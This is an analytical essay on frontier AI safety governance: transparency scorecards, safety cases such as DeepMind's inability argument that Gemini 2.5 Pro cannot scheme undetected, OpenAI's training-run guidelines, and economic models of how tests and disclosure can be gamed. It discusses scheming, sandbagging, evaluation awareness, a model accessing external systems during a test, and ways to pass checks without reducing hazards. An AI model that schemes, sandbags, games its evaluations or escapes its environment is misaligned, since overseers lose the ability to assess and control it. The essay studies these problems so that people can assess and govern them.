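A vague answer counts as an answer on the OECD questionnaire, but in a scored report the scorer can reject it. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the scored report for OpenAI's model o3, includes a statement that OpenAI trained the model on "diverse datasets", including public information from the internet, material from partners, and data from users and human trainers. The statement answers a question about where the data came from, but the researchers gave it a score of zero.

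Scoring also reveals when every company omits the same fact, which someone reading their reports separately might never notice. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to measure its models. This overlap matters because a high score means little if the model has already seen the questions.

The questionnaire and the index also give different comparisons of Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI looks more open judging by the two companies' answers on testing. In the index, however, Anthropic earned nearly every point that OpenAI earned, plus others, without having submitted a report. The only points that OpenAI earned and Anthropic did not were for a reward scheme for people who report flaws and a policy on keeping and deleting data. The questionnaire and the index cover different questions, so they don't contradict each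 other, but the length of an answer is evidently a poor guide to how much a company discloses.

A company can score zero on an indicator because the search missed its disclosure. When Wan and colleagues compared their own searches with those of the AI agent, on an average of 13 indicators per company the agent had found information that the researchers had missed, and on eight it had missed information they had found. They combined the findings, but both searches may have overlooked the same page. This error is less likely for companies that submit their own reports, which may partly explain their higher scores.

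The OECD's questions are mostly about a company's practices, while Stanford's are about specific disclosures, so comparing the two lists does not isolate the effect of who judges the answers. Having outsiders score the OECD reports would be a better test. Participating companies objected when researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed a system for doing this. The OECD reports that participants "strongly object" to ranking, arguing that it could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part.

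Whether scoring discourages honesty depends on what the scorer rewards. A ranking of safety practices would penalise a company for admitting a weakness, but Stanford's researchers give a point for disclosure whether the news is good or bad, so admitting a weakness does not lower a company's score. There is more evidence that scoring discourages participation. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the researchers approached submitted reports, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. Microsoft and Cohere declined to take part in the 2025 index, yet both have filed reports with the OECD. Their reasons may have had nothing to do with scoring, since one company told the researchers that its team was too busy. Companies can refuse an outside scorer's questions much more easily than they can avoid being scored. For example, xAI and Midjourney did not answer the questions but were scored anyway.

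### Disclosures written for the list

Companies changed what they published in response to the index. In 2024, they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and some set up internal processes for preparing their reports. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new disclosures made up roughly half of their points.

This is mostly what the index is meant to do, which is to get companies to disclose more. It becomes gaming when a company earns a point for an uninformative disclosure. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that in earlier editions a company could do this by describing a language model as capable of "text generation". The new indicator requires companies to list the capabilities they specifically trained for. Tightening the list this way makes the index somewhat harder to game, but its scores can no longer be compared with those from earlier years.

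Companies also tend to supply information they lose little by disclosing. Nine of the 13 named the firm that provided their computing power, which was the only one of the 34 indicators on resources that a large majority met. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

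### Points for an unsafe model

Five of the 100 indicators concern a model's risks, and another five concern the safeguards its developer has trained into it. One of these indicators is whether the developer evaluated the model's risks before release and published the evaluation at release. If Larch's developer published a test in which Larch broke into every practice network, the developer would earn the point, just as it would if every attack had failed. The score is therefore no better than a "yes" on ALTAI at separating a safe Larch from an unsafe one.

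Anyone who reads the published test will learn that Larch can break into networks. Developers can earn further points by releasing the code and prompts, which outsiders could use to repeat the test. The index is therefore much better at improving auditability than at detecting unsafe models, and people who look only at the total score will miss most of its value.

A developer may earn some points for less safe choices. For example, it earns a point for releasing its model's weights, the numerical values that determine how the model behaves. If Larch's safety depended on staff monitoring its users, releasing the weights would raise the developer's score but let people run Larch without that monitoring.

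A developer that has never evaluated its model's risks will lose points unless it falsely claims that it has. A developer that ran a poor test and published it will usually still get the points. A deceptive developer can publish the weaker of two tests and get the same point as an honest one, because scorers compare the disclosure with the indicator and do not inspect the company's records. Not disclosing results might be a weak sign of trouble if companies with bad results are less willing to publish them, but companies also withhold information to protect trade secrets.

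Outside reviewers can grade the quality of developers' safety work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives companies letter grades based partly on a survey of 34 questions, six of them about external testing before release. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, but OpenAI led on risk assessment, partly because of its broader set of evaluations. Knowing how many kinds of test a developer runs is more informative than knowing only that it runs tests, because more kinds of test give it more chances to find a hazard.

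## How a safety case reaches its conclusion

The claims in a safety case depend on one another, so one bad claim can leave the conclusion unsupported. On a fixed question list such as Stanford's index, each answer is scored separately. The developer of Larch could lose the point for one indicator and still earn the next, and nobody would have to explain what the total implies about Larch's safety.

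### The parts of a case

Safety engineers often draw a case as a diagram in a notation called Claims-Arguments-Evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "Larch cannot break into a well-defended company network". Evidence is a test result, a record or some other finding. An argument explains why the evidence, if sound, supports the claim. For example, the developer of Larch argues that real intrusions are no easier than its test tasks.

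The explanation of how the evidence supports the claim is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a template co-developed by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The template supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence alone, without explaining why that evidence should rule out every new kind of attack.

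The diagram starts with a top-level claim, which specifies the version of the model, who can use it, which tools it can access, what harm the case covers and how much of that harm is acceptable. The developer then divides this claim into sub-claims, and divides those again until evidence can settle each one.

Every division of a claim into sub-claims needs a warrant, which is a reason to believe that the sub-claims cover the whole claim. Barrett and colleagues, for instance, divide a model's situational awareness into knowledge of facts about language models and their deployment, the ability to relate those facts to an objective, and active searching for information about its current deployment and oversight. Their diagram includes a warrant that these three components completely define situational awareness. If that definition is wrong, tests of all three could miss a form of awareness that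 matters.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, piece of evidence or step in the argument. One defeater in the same diagram is that a misaligned AI (one with goals its developer did not intend) could cause harm without situational awareness.

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to safety cases, aims for a case in which no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). The developer therefore has to look for such doubts, called defeaters, and answer them with more evidence, a better argument or a narrower claim. If any doubt remains, someone has to assess the risk, tell the decision-makers about it and accept it.

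A safety case also needs to state what would make it invalid, such as an update to the model, a jump in the model's test scores or a wider group of users. Otherwise, a case that was sound when written can become false without any change to the document.

### DeepMind's case about scheming

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published one of the few safety cases for a real frontier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It addressed the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Outside reviewers found DeepMind's paper unusually explicit about the case's structure and some of its weaknesses. They could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case when deciding to release Gemini or had published it as research.

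DeepMind did not try to show that Gemini's goals were good, which would have been harder. It accepted that the model might be misaligned and argued that it would be unable to cause severe harm even so. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. It has two branches:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of top humans and at least basic situational awareness.
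2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these capabilities.

If both statements are true, the conclusion follows, because a model cannot do something that requires an ability it lacks. The only uncertainty is therefore whether the two statements are true, and DeepMind supported them in very different ways.

| Claim | DeepMind's support | What DeepMind had to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm requires basic situational awareness | Expert consensus, with citations to earlier papers | How much awareness counts as "basic" |
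| Severe harm requires top human-level stealth | Threat modelling (working out how harm could come about) and examples | The human benchmark and the oversight to assume |
| Gemini lacks top human-level stealth | 5 evaluations, compared with human results | The tasks and the people to compare Gemini with |
| Gemini lacks basic situational awareness | 11 evaluations | The tasks and the success rate that would count as awareness |

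No evaluation supports the first branch, whose claim about stealth rests on an analogy with employees. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable skill. This assumes that companies will watch their AI systems at least as closely as they watch their staff.

All 16 evaluations support the second branch. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), DeepMind's technical report on the model, Gemini never succeeded on 8 of the 11 awareness evaluations in 50 trials. Its highest success rate on the other three was 42%. It had low success rates on three of the five stealth evaluations, and DeepMind called its overall stealth performance "moderate". The evidence that Gemini lacked awareness was therefore stronger than the evidence that it lacked stealth.

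A model that fails in all 50 trials could still have a true success rate of almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If thousands of employees used the model every day, and their work gave it similar opportunities, it could succeed fairly often.

### The choices behind the case

DeepMind also chose which hazard the case addresses, a choice the table leaves out. The company's safety framework covers misuse, misalignment and the use of AI to speed up AI research, but this case covers only misalignment. In its threat models, a model working inside the company sabotages code, research or decisions. Misuse, such as a person using Gemini to plan an attack, would need a different case.

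DeepMind did not put a figure on "severe harm". In a separate paper, it excluded harms that happen regularly, such as a self-driving car crash, included the permanent destruction of humanity, and left society to decide which harms in between count as severe. Buhl and colleagues, by contrast, specified a number of deaths and a yearly probability in the safety case they sketched. These numbers let a reviewer judge whether the evidence meets the standard, which would be hard to do without them.

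DeepMind set thresholds for how often a model had to succeed at the awareness evaluations to count as aware, and called them "somewhat arbitrary". The choice of benchmark for stealth mattered at least as much. If DeepMind had compared Gemini's stealth with an average employee's, a moderate performance might not have been reassuring.

Finally, DeepMind intended the case to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors for only four months. A time limit is sensible, but the outside reviewers point out that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities DeepMind argues the models lack. Planning and an understanding of its surroundings make a model more useful, but they could also make it better at scheming. A limit tied to test scores would therefore be safer than one tied to the calendar alone.

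In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues narrowed the argument to whether a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 could deliberately sabotage the code of a company they call Robot-Corp. This claim is easier to check than a broader one because a reviewer knows which action to look for and where. But a good result would provide little evidence about Gemini in any other job.

### Doubts that DeepMind left open

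DeepMind itself listed many defeaters, and several concern the first branch. A model might work so fast, or write code so far beyond human understanding, that it could cause harm without being very stealthy. It might also have more opportunities to cause harm than any one employee. Companies might review its work less carefully than a person's, because there is too much of it or because careful review costs money.

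Other defeaters concern the evaluations. If the tasks were too hard or too specific, a model could fail them and still be capable of sabotage in its normal work. DeepMind had few human results to compare with Gemini's and warned readers to take them "with a pinch of salt". Better software around the model might also bring out abilities that did not appear in the tests.

The most awkward possibility is that Gemini recognised the tests (evaluation awareness) or deliberately did badly on them (sandbagging). Either could affect both sets of evaluations at once, which would weaken the second branch's apparent backup, that DeepMind may be right about situational awareness even if it is wrong about stealth.

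Suppose a reader thinks that, despite Gemini's results, there is a 20% chance it has top human-level stealth and a 20% chance it has basic awareness. If the two possible errors are independent, the chance that it has both is 4%. If the same flaw would have hidden both, the chance could be as high as 20%, in which case the second sub-claim adds no assurance. Guidance on Claims-Arguments-Evidence discourages arguments that need only one of two sub-claims to hold, because a reader often needs both to be confident in the conclusion.

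DeepMind disclosed defeaters that it considered important but still expected its safety case to hold in the near future. It did not estimate how likely the defeaters were, and it did not complete the final step of a safety case, which is to justify accepting the remaining risk.

Incidents in 2026 have weakened inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it isn't capable of causing serious harm. In one incident, reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during a cyber test. Barrett and colleagues expect to remove the inability argument from any future version of their safety case. Developers will then have to rely more on arguments that their safeguards would stop a capable model, or that the model can be trusted.

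### Templates, risk reports and training runs

The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have since helped write templates and sketches, including one for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities and another for arguing that safeguards would contain a misaligned model. The cyber template starts with a model of the risk, moves to test tasks that stand in for real attacks, and ends with the results. The template sets the structure of the argument, but the developer chooses the content.

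In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the institute argue that such cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but they also set out open questions about method. Feakins and colleagues note that researchers have yet to settle basic questions, such as which notation to use and what the top-level claim should be. Two developers could therefore both follow good current practice and produce cases that are difficult to compare.

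Anthropic publishes risk reports, including a 2025 pilot on whether its models might sabotage work inside the company and a later report on Claude Opus 4.6. The pilot considered several routes to harm and combined arguments about what the models could not do, what safeguards would prevent and how far the models could be trusted. A risk report can conclude that a risk is worryingly high and still be good, but a safety case with that conclusion would have failed, so a developer writing a safety case has a stronger reason to avoid it.

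OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 apply earlier in a model's life. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The most detailed account is Bu Shuqing's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Bu reports that OpenAI is still putting the guidelines into practice and expects to revise them.

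The documentation must cover how training discourages misaligned behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. For example, staff should look for signs that a model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what AI agents do during training, evaluation and internal use. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

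Another team member then looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report, which includes an independent view of the risk. After the training team replies, the case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the case's contents. The company also needs a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case.

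These rules supply much of what DeepMind's case lacked. The author of the dissenting report is responsible for finding defeaters, and the pause plan sets out what happens when the case stops being valid. Individual vetoes prevent a worried leader from being outvoted. But the dissent's author and the leaders with vetoes all work for OpenAI, so the safeguards depend on staff being free to object and on auditors seeing enough to judge the case for themselves.

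Both conditions are in dispute. OpenAI fired three safety and alignment employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that communications about the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is their own account of a contested event, but if they are right, someone writing a dissenting report might hold back the most serious criticisms.

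The other dispute concerns outside access. OpenAI had invited Apollo Research to assess its work from inside the company, and six evaluators were due to spend four months there. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Apollo's head of research now says OpenAI has limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls that a mischaracterisation. A report from a small news outlet is weak evidence of who is right, but the disagreement shows how vague "enough access" is.

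### The case for a tailored argument

A developer can write a safety case for a hazard as soon as it recognises it. Few people drafting a general questionnaire in 2020 would have thought to ask whether a model could hide its goals from its supervisors. DeepMind could address that question without waiting for a committee to add it to a list. It could also tailor the argument to its own model and to internal use, where a question about public sales would have been irrelevant.

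The second advantage is that the developer carries the burden of proof, so a gap in the argument counts against the developer. This is efficient because the developer usually knows the model better than any regulator.

That advantage depends on what happens when the argument fails. OpenAI's guidelines let leaders stop a training run, so an unconvincing case can have consequences. If the developer of Larch could publish a weak case and release the model anyway, the burden of proof would have no practical effect.

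A safety case also shows the developer's reasoning. DeepMind's conclusion about Gemini depended on a comparison between AI systems and employees. Because DeepMind wrote this assumption down, outsiders could challenge it without access to the model. Few readers would have guessed it if DeepMind had reported only that Gemini passed its safety evaluations. Showing the reasoning helps most when a developer is careless but honest, since a deceptive one can leave a damaging fact out of an otherwise clear argument.

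Fixed lists take less work to complete than safety cases, and a regulator can enforce them more easily because every company must answer the same questions. These advantages matter more for familiar hazards with agreed tests than for scheming, where experts still disagree about what to measure.

### Judging a finished model

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but object that most frontier AI cases come too late. In older industries, engineers use a safety case to guide the design. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one part of the argument. Frontier AI cases tend to begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong.

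DeepMind's case fits this description. Every evaluation tested a model that had already been trained, and the argument would have been the same no matter how carefully DeepMind had trained the model. The case could help DeepMind decide whether to use Gemini, but it offered little guidance on how to build a safer successor.

Feakins and colleagues want developers to start by identifying hazards and removing those they can. Developers should then reduce the likelihood or severity of harm from the rest, and record who accepts the remaining risk. Their example is a model that has learned about chemical or biological weapons from its training data. The developer may be unable to remove all of that information, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. It then adds further safeguards because this training is imperfect. The safety case explains each decision and any new problem it creates.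 For instance, training a model on human preferences can make it more likely to flatter its users.

Critics question why developers consider only very large harms. One influential framework for frontier safety cases defines catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A model that pursues the wrong goal has the same underlying fault whether the damage is large or small, so a developer that waits for a large harm may ignore useful warnings.

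One reply is that nobody can design a frontier model as engineers design an engine. Its abilities emerge during training, so developers have to discover many of them through tests. OpenAI says this "emergent complexity" makes it hard to write rigorous safety cases for AI. Feakins and colleagues partly agree, because they doubt that mathematical proofs of correctness are feasible for such large networks. But developers still choose the data, the rewards and the model's architecture, and they can explain those choices even if they cannot predict every result.

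OpenAI's guidelines partly meet the objection because they apply during training and require staff to look for flawed training tasks that reward misbehaviour. DeepMind could reply that its aim was narrower and that a test-based argument is still useful for a decision about one model. That is reasonable, but the long record of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation then does little to support the result. As Feakins and colleagues argue, developers cannot rely on that record if they leave out the methods behind it.

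### Whether companies will make strong cases at all

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, which are thorough, checkable arguments that the risk of an existential catastrophe is very low. He suggests limiting that risk to about 0.25% over a company's lifetime. If companies build AI that outperforms top human experts within four years, he puts their chance of making such a case at less than 20%.

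The company would probably have to protect its model from the most capable state hackers, which Greenblatt expects to be extremely difficult in the time available. It would also have to deal with scheming. Even if the evidence were quite favourable, he imagines the probability of scheming might fall only to about 3%. Reaching 0.25% would then require further evidence, or safeguards, strong enough to multiply the odds of safety by about 12.

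Greenblatt also expects companies to continue without a convincing safety case, because a pause could last for years and leave them far behind their competitors. He thinks a relatively responsible company might even be right to continue, because withdrawing would leave development to less careful ones. He would rather have researchers collect evidence about risk, since setting out to argue that a model is safe might bias their judgement.

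Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. They argue that Greenblatt's criticism applies to how AI researchers have used safety cases, and that safety engineers have made similar criticisms for years. This reply answers the worry about method better than the worry about incentives, because a company could follow the best engineering practice and still release a model when the argument for its safety was inadequate.

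There is some evidence that companies will pause despite competition. eWeek reported that in August 2026 OpenAI stopped its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. But OpenAI acted after a model had accessed external systems. Stopping because a safety argument is incomplete, without an incident, would be a harder test of its guidelines.

A company could aim for a less demanding standard, such as a 5% risk. Greenblatt agrees this would be more feasible but thinks it would have little benefit over ordinary risk analysis. He is probably right if the company intends to release the model whatever the analysis finds. But if a regulator or the company's own leaders would stop the release over an unfavorable finding, even a modest case could change the outcome. The developer would then also have a stronger incentive to choose a claim it knows it can defend.

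## What changes when the developer chooses the question

A developer that writes a safety case chooses which claim to defend and usually which tests to run to support it. With a fixed question list, the developer has less say over the questions but can read them in advance. Economists have modelled both situations, though mostly for prosecutors, salespeople and teachers. Three of their results help explain how an unsafe model could pass under either approach, in some cases without anyone lying.

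### A test designed to pass

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor doesn't know whether this defendant is guilty, but chooses how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome. The judge knows how the prosecutor chose to investigate, reasons correctly about probabilities, and convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty.

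The theoretical model also applies to a developer that wants approval and a regulator that wants to approve only safe AI models. Suppose that 30% of AI models are safe and that the regulator approves one when it is at least 50% confident that it is safe. With no evidence, the regulator would reject every model. If developers ran a test that perfectly separated safe models from unsafe ones, the regulator would approve the 30% that are safe.

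Developers can double the number of approvals from 300 to 600 by using a worse test, one that passes every safe model and 3/7 of the unsafe ones. Of 1,000 models, 300 are safe and 700 are unsafe, so 300 of each pass. Each model that passes has exactly a 50% chance of being safe, which is enough for the regulator to approve it. The regulator therefore approves all 600, including 300 unsafe models. This happens even though nobody falsifies a result and the regulator knows that developers designed the test to win as many approvals as possible.

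A pass on this test is informative, because its multiplier of 7/3 in the odds formula raises the odds of safety from 3:7 to even. But the regulator is no better off. Without the test, it would wrongly reject the 300 safe models among the 1,000, and with the test it wrongly approves 300 unsafe ones. A 50% threshold implies that these two mistakes are equally bad, so the developers get all the benefit of the evidence.

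In such a test for Larch, the developer might set up a practice network and count the model as safe if it fails to break in. A hard enough network would keep out every safe model, but also some dangerous ones, which the test would then count as safe. DeepMind listed overly hard tasks among the doubts about its own case, and a developer can set one by honest mistake. The persuasion model shows why a developer might be slow to correct that mistake.

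Within the model, the regulator's best defence is to raise the threshold. The table shows, for each level of confidence, the test that would win developers the most approvals, still assuming 30% of models are safe.

| Confidence the regulator requires | Unsafe models that pass | All models approved | Approved models that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 14% | 40% | 25% |
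| 90% | 5% | 33% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 30.3% | 1% |

If the regulator sets the threshold at 99% and enforces it, developers have to run an almost perfect test. If it announces 90% but tends to accept 60%, they will design their tests for 60%.

The developers' test also leaves them no margin. If the regulator required 51% confidence instead of 50%, it would approve none of the 600 models. In Robertson's version of the courtroom example, the judge is loss-averse, weighing losses more heavily than equal gains, and a prosecutor who underestimates this loss aversion will fail to persuade the judge. Some uncertainty about the standard may therefore push developers towards better tests. A regulator can make only limited use of this, because companies are entitled to know roughly what the law requires.

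The starting assumption also affects whether developers test. If 80% of models are safe, as in the original Larch example, and the regulator approves any model it considers at least 50% likely to be safe, developers get approval without any evidence and have no reason to test. A safety case presumes that the system is unsafe, which gives the developer a reason to produce evidence.

A fixed list prevents the developer from designing the test only if the list specifies the test. ALTAI's question about red teaming doesn't specify one, so a developer that answers yes has as much freedom to choose the test as one writing a safety case, and the reader may never learn which test it chose. In that respect, a loose question is worse than the situation Kamenica and Gentzkow describe, in which the judge at least knows how the prosecutor investigated.

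Developers could be required to disclose how they designed their tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on the politics of measuring AI capabilities, recommends such disclosure for benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. It concedes that disclosure would not end strategic design but argues that it would make such design "legible and contestable". The persuasion model suggests that being contestable matters more than being legible. The judge in that model already understands the investigation perfectly but gains nothing from this understanding, because the judge can only convict or acquit. A regulator that can reject the test and demand a harder one is in a much stronger position.

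The developer in this model is closer to negligent than deceptive. It doesn't know whether its AI model is unsafe, and it has chosen a test that may not tell it. A deceptive developer already knows about the hazard and can pick a test it expects the AI model to pass, so its choice of test is a clue to what it knows. A reviewer of a safety case can ask why the developer chose this network and not a more realistic one, but a tick on a list gives the reviewer little to ask about.

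### Reading silence as bad news

Unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who has to report everything, most developers can leave things out. Two papers from 1981 examine what happens when a seller may stay silent but may not lie.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a box that could hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number, and the buyer knows that the seller knows. The buyer can check any statement for free after the sale. If the seller labels the box "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best by giving the true number.

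Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for an interested party that supplies data to a decision-maker, such as a firm reporting to its regulator. The regulator assumes that anything missing is as unfavourable as it could be, so the firm discloses everything. Milgrom acknowledges that this also requires the regulator to be able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know".

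Under these assumptions, a safety case would need no list of compulsory questions. If the regulator knew that Larch's developer had run five attack tests and the case reported only four, the regulator would assume that Larch had broken into the network in the fifth, so the developer would gain nothing by leaving that result out.

But regulators have limited time, and Milgrom shows that this changes the outcome. If a buyer can take in only some of the data, the seller presents the most favourable items, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst item shown. A reviewer who has time to examine only 10 of a developer's 40 evaluations should therefore not let the developer choose the 10. Occasional spot checks of the other 30 would help.

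The argument fails more seriously when nobody outside the company knows whether a piece of evidence exists. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) tries to explain why managers withhold information that would cost the firm nothing to reveal. One explanation is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news, so they can't assume that silence means bad news.

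Suppose again that 80% of models are safe, and that a test reveals whether a model is safe. Developers publish good results but stay silent if the results are bad or they never ran the test. If half of developers have run the test, a silent developer's model has a 67% chance of being safe. If 90% have, the chance drops to 29%. If no more than three-quarters have, a regulator that approves models at 50% confidence would approve every silent developer's model, including all the unsafe ones.

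With a compulsory question, a developer can no longer simply leave out a subject on which it has a bad result. If every developer must state whether it has tested its models for help with cyberattacks and attach all the results, a developer with a bad result has to disclose it, refuse to answer or falsely deny that it ran the test. Refusing looks bad, and both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act penalise false statements of this kind. Dye later found, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has information. A compulsory question has a similar effect because it puts on record whether the developer has evidence.

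This is probably the best theoretical argument for putting fixed questions to deceptive developers. It applies only to questions that require results.

Fixed questions can also alert the audience to a hazard. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, model a monopolist whose product may have an adverse effect that some consumers have never heard of. These consumers don't know that anything is missing, so scepticism doesn't protect them. The more of them there are, the less likely the firm is to disclose the effect.

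### The cost of having to tell

Compulsory disclosure can discourage testing, mainly by negligent developers. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) point out that a firm that must disclose what it learns about a product's risks has less reason to learn about them. Under voluntary disclosure, it can run a test and keep quiet if the result is bad. A disclosure duty removes that option, so the firm may not test at all. If enough firms respond this way, the duty defeats its purpose because they have little to disclose.

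The effect of disclosure rules on testing depends on who pays for harm. In an earlier version of the paper, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) found that firms test more under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure when they are not liable for harm, or are liable only if negligent. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm its product causes, the two rules work equally well. But a frontier developer might not be able to pay for a catastrophe, so liability may deter it less than the model assumes.

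A question that accepts "no, we have not tested" is risky because a negligent developer can answer it honestly without penalty and might end up better off than a careful one. The remedy is to require the test as well as the answer. A safety case imposes a similar requirement if a reviewer enforces the burden of proof. The developer can still support its claim with a weak test, though, so it still matters who designs the test.

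Some developers have a commercial reason to stay silent. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI company that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning lets defenders protect themselves, but it also suggests to a rival that the company is ahead, and the rival may speed up its own research. Ding's example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software.

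In Ding's model, whenever warnings make rivals speed up, the more advanced companies warn less often because they have a more valuable lead to lose. This is a problem for voluntary disclosure, since those companies are also the most likely to have found something dangerous. Rewarding companies for warnings produces more warnings but also more racing. A confidential channel can sharply reduce how often a public warning prompts a rival to speed up. Ding did not study compulsory questions, but the result suggests that developers would have less reason to resist them if they could answer sensitive ones privately to a regulator.

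### Effort follows the list

Knowing the questions in advance also affects what a developer works on. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. The worker decides how to divide a limited amount of effort. In the simplest version, an hour of work is equally burdensome whichever task it goes to, and the worker will do a certain amount without any reward.

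Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers according to pupils' scores on standardised tests. Critics of the idea expect teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics can be right when the unmeasured task is essential and competes for the same effort. The best contract may then pay a fixed wage with no reward for the measured task, even when the employer can measure that task well.

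Suppose Larch's safety team would willingly spend 60 days testing for attacks by users and 40 days looking for hazards that nobody has named. If a regulator makes release depend on a list that covers just attacks by users, only work on the list brings the release closer. In the simplest version of the model, even a small reward for that work shifts all 100 days to the list. The team becomes better at testing for attacks but stops looking for anything else, such as flaws that Larch plants in customers' code.

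The opposite can happen if one task makes the other easier. A team that builds good testing software to answer the listed questions may find it easier to look for other hazards too. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that rewarding measured work is more worthwhile in such cases. Which effect is stronger among frontier developers is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a company with a large safety team and one with a small, overworked team.

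How much a list distorts effort also depends on what the developer would have done without it. A conscientious developer may give up a valuable search for hazards, while a negligent one was doing little unrewarded safety work anyway, so the list displaces less and at least gets the listed tests done. Removing the reward would help only with developers that would look for hazards unprompted. This gives some support to ALTAI's status as a voluntary exercise for well-meaning teams, but not to relying on it for everyone else.

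A deceptive developer can go further and improve the test result without reducing the hazard. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. Volkswagen's emissions cheating is the best-known industrial example. For Larch, the equivalent would be to train the model to refuse the exact requests in a published test while it still helps with the same attack when the request is reworded.

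Safety cases also distort how developers spend their effort. Reviewers see the argument and the evidence, so a developer has reason to spend its time polishing them and running tests that support claims it has already chosen. Reviewers can't easily see how hard the developer looked for hazards that the case leaves out. The distortion is smaller if the developer has to justify its search for hazards in the case and can't predict which parts a reviewer will challenge.

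Holmstrom and Milgrom's work on job design suggests another remedy, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could have one team answer the regulator's questions and pay a second team, with no targets for passing, to look for anything those questions miss. The second team's budget would need protection, since a company in a hurry could move that team's staff to the first.

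### Hidden questions and combined scores

If known questions attract too much effort, one response is to hide them. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, tested this idea for benchmarks in a simulation with six AI companies, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. The companies divided their budgets between research, safety and product work, and learned from their scores what each benchmark rewarded. Although nobody programmed them to game the tests, they did so when investing in benchmark performance raised scores faster than investing in what customers needed.

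Hiding the test items and their weights narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, so secrecy seems useful but unreliable. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses. They partly built the gap into it by giving benchmarks and customers different priorities. Customer satisfaction is also a poor stand-in for safety, because a customer may be very satisfied with code that has a hidden flaw.

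Even if a checklist is kept secret, a regulator can be unable to enforce it as a whole when it could enforce each item alone. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, study a regulator that can observe only a system's outputs and wants rules under which compliant companies enter the market and non-compliant ones choose to stay out. They prove that such rules exist only if every mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. A checklist can fail this condition even when each of its items satisfies it.

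Suppose a list requires Larch to refuse at least 70% of dangerous requests about cyberattacks and at least 70% of those about biological weapons. One version of Larch refuses every cyber request but only half of the biological ones, and another does the reverse, so each version fails one item. If the developer sends each request to one of the two versions at random, Larch refuses 75% of both kinds and passes. Neither version has improved, and a determined user can repeat a request until the version that is weaker on that topic answers it.

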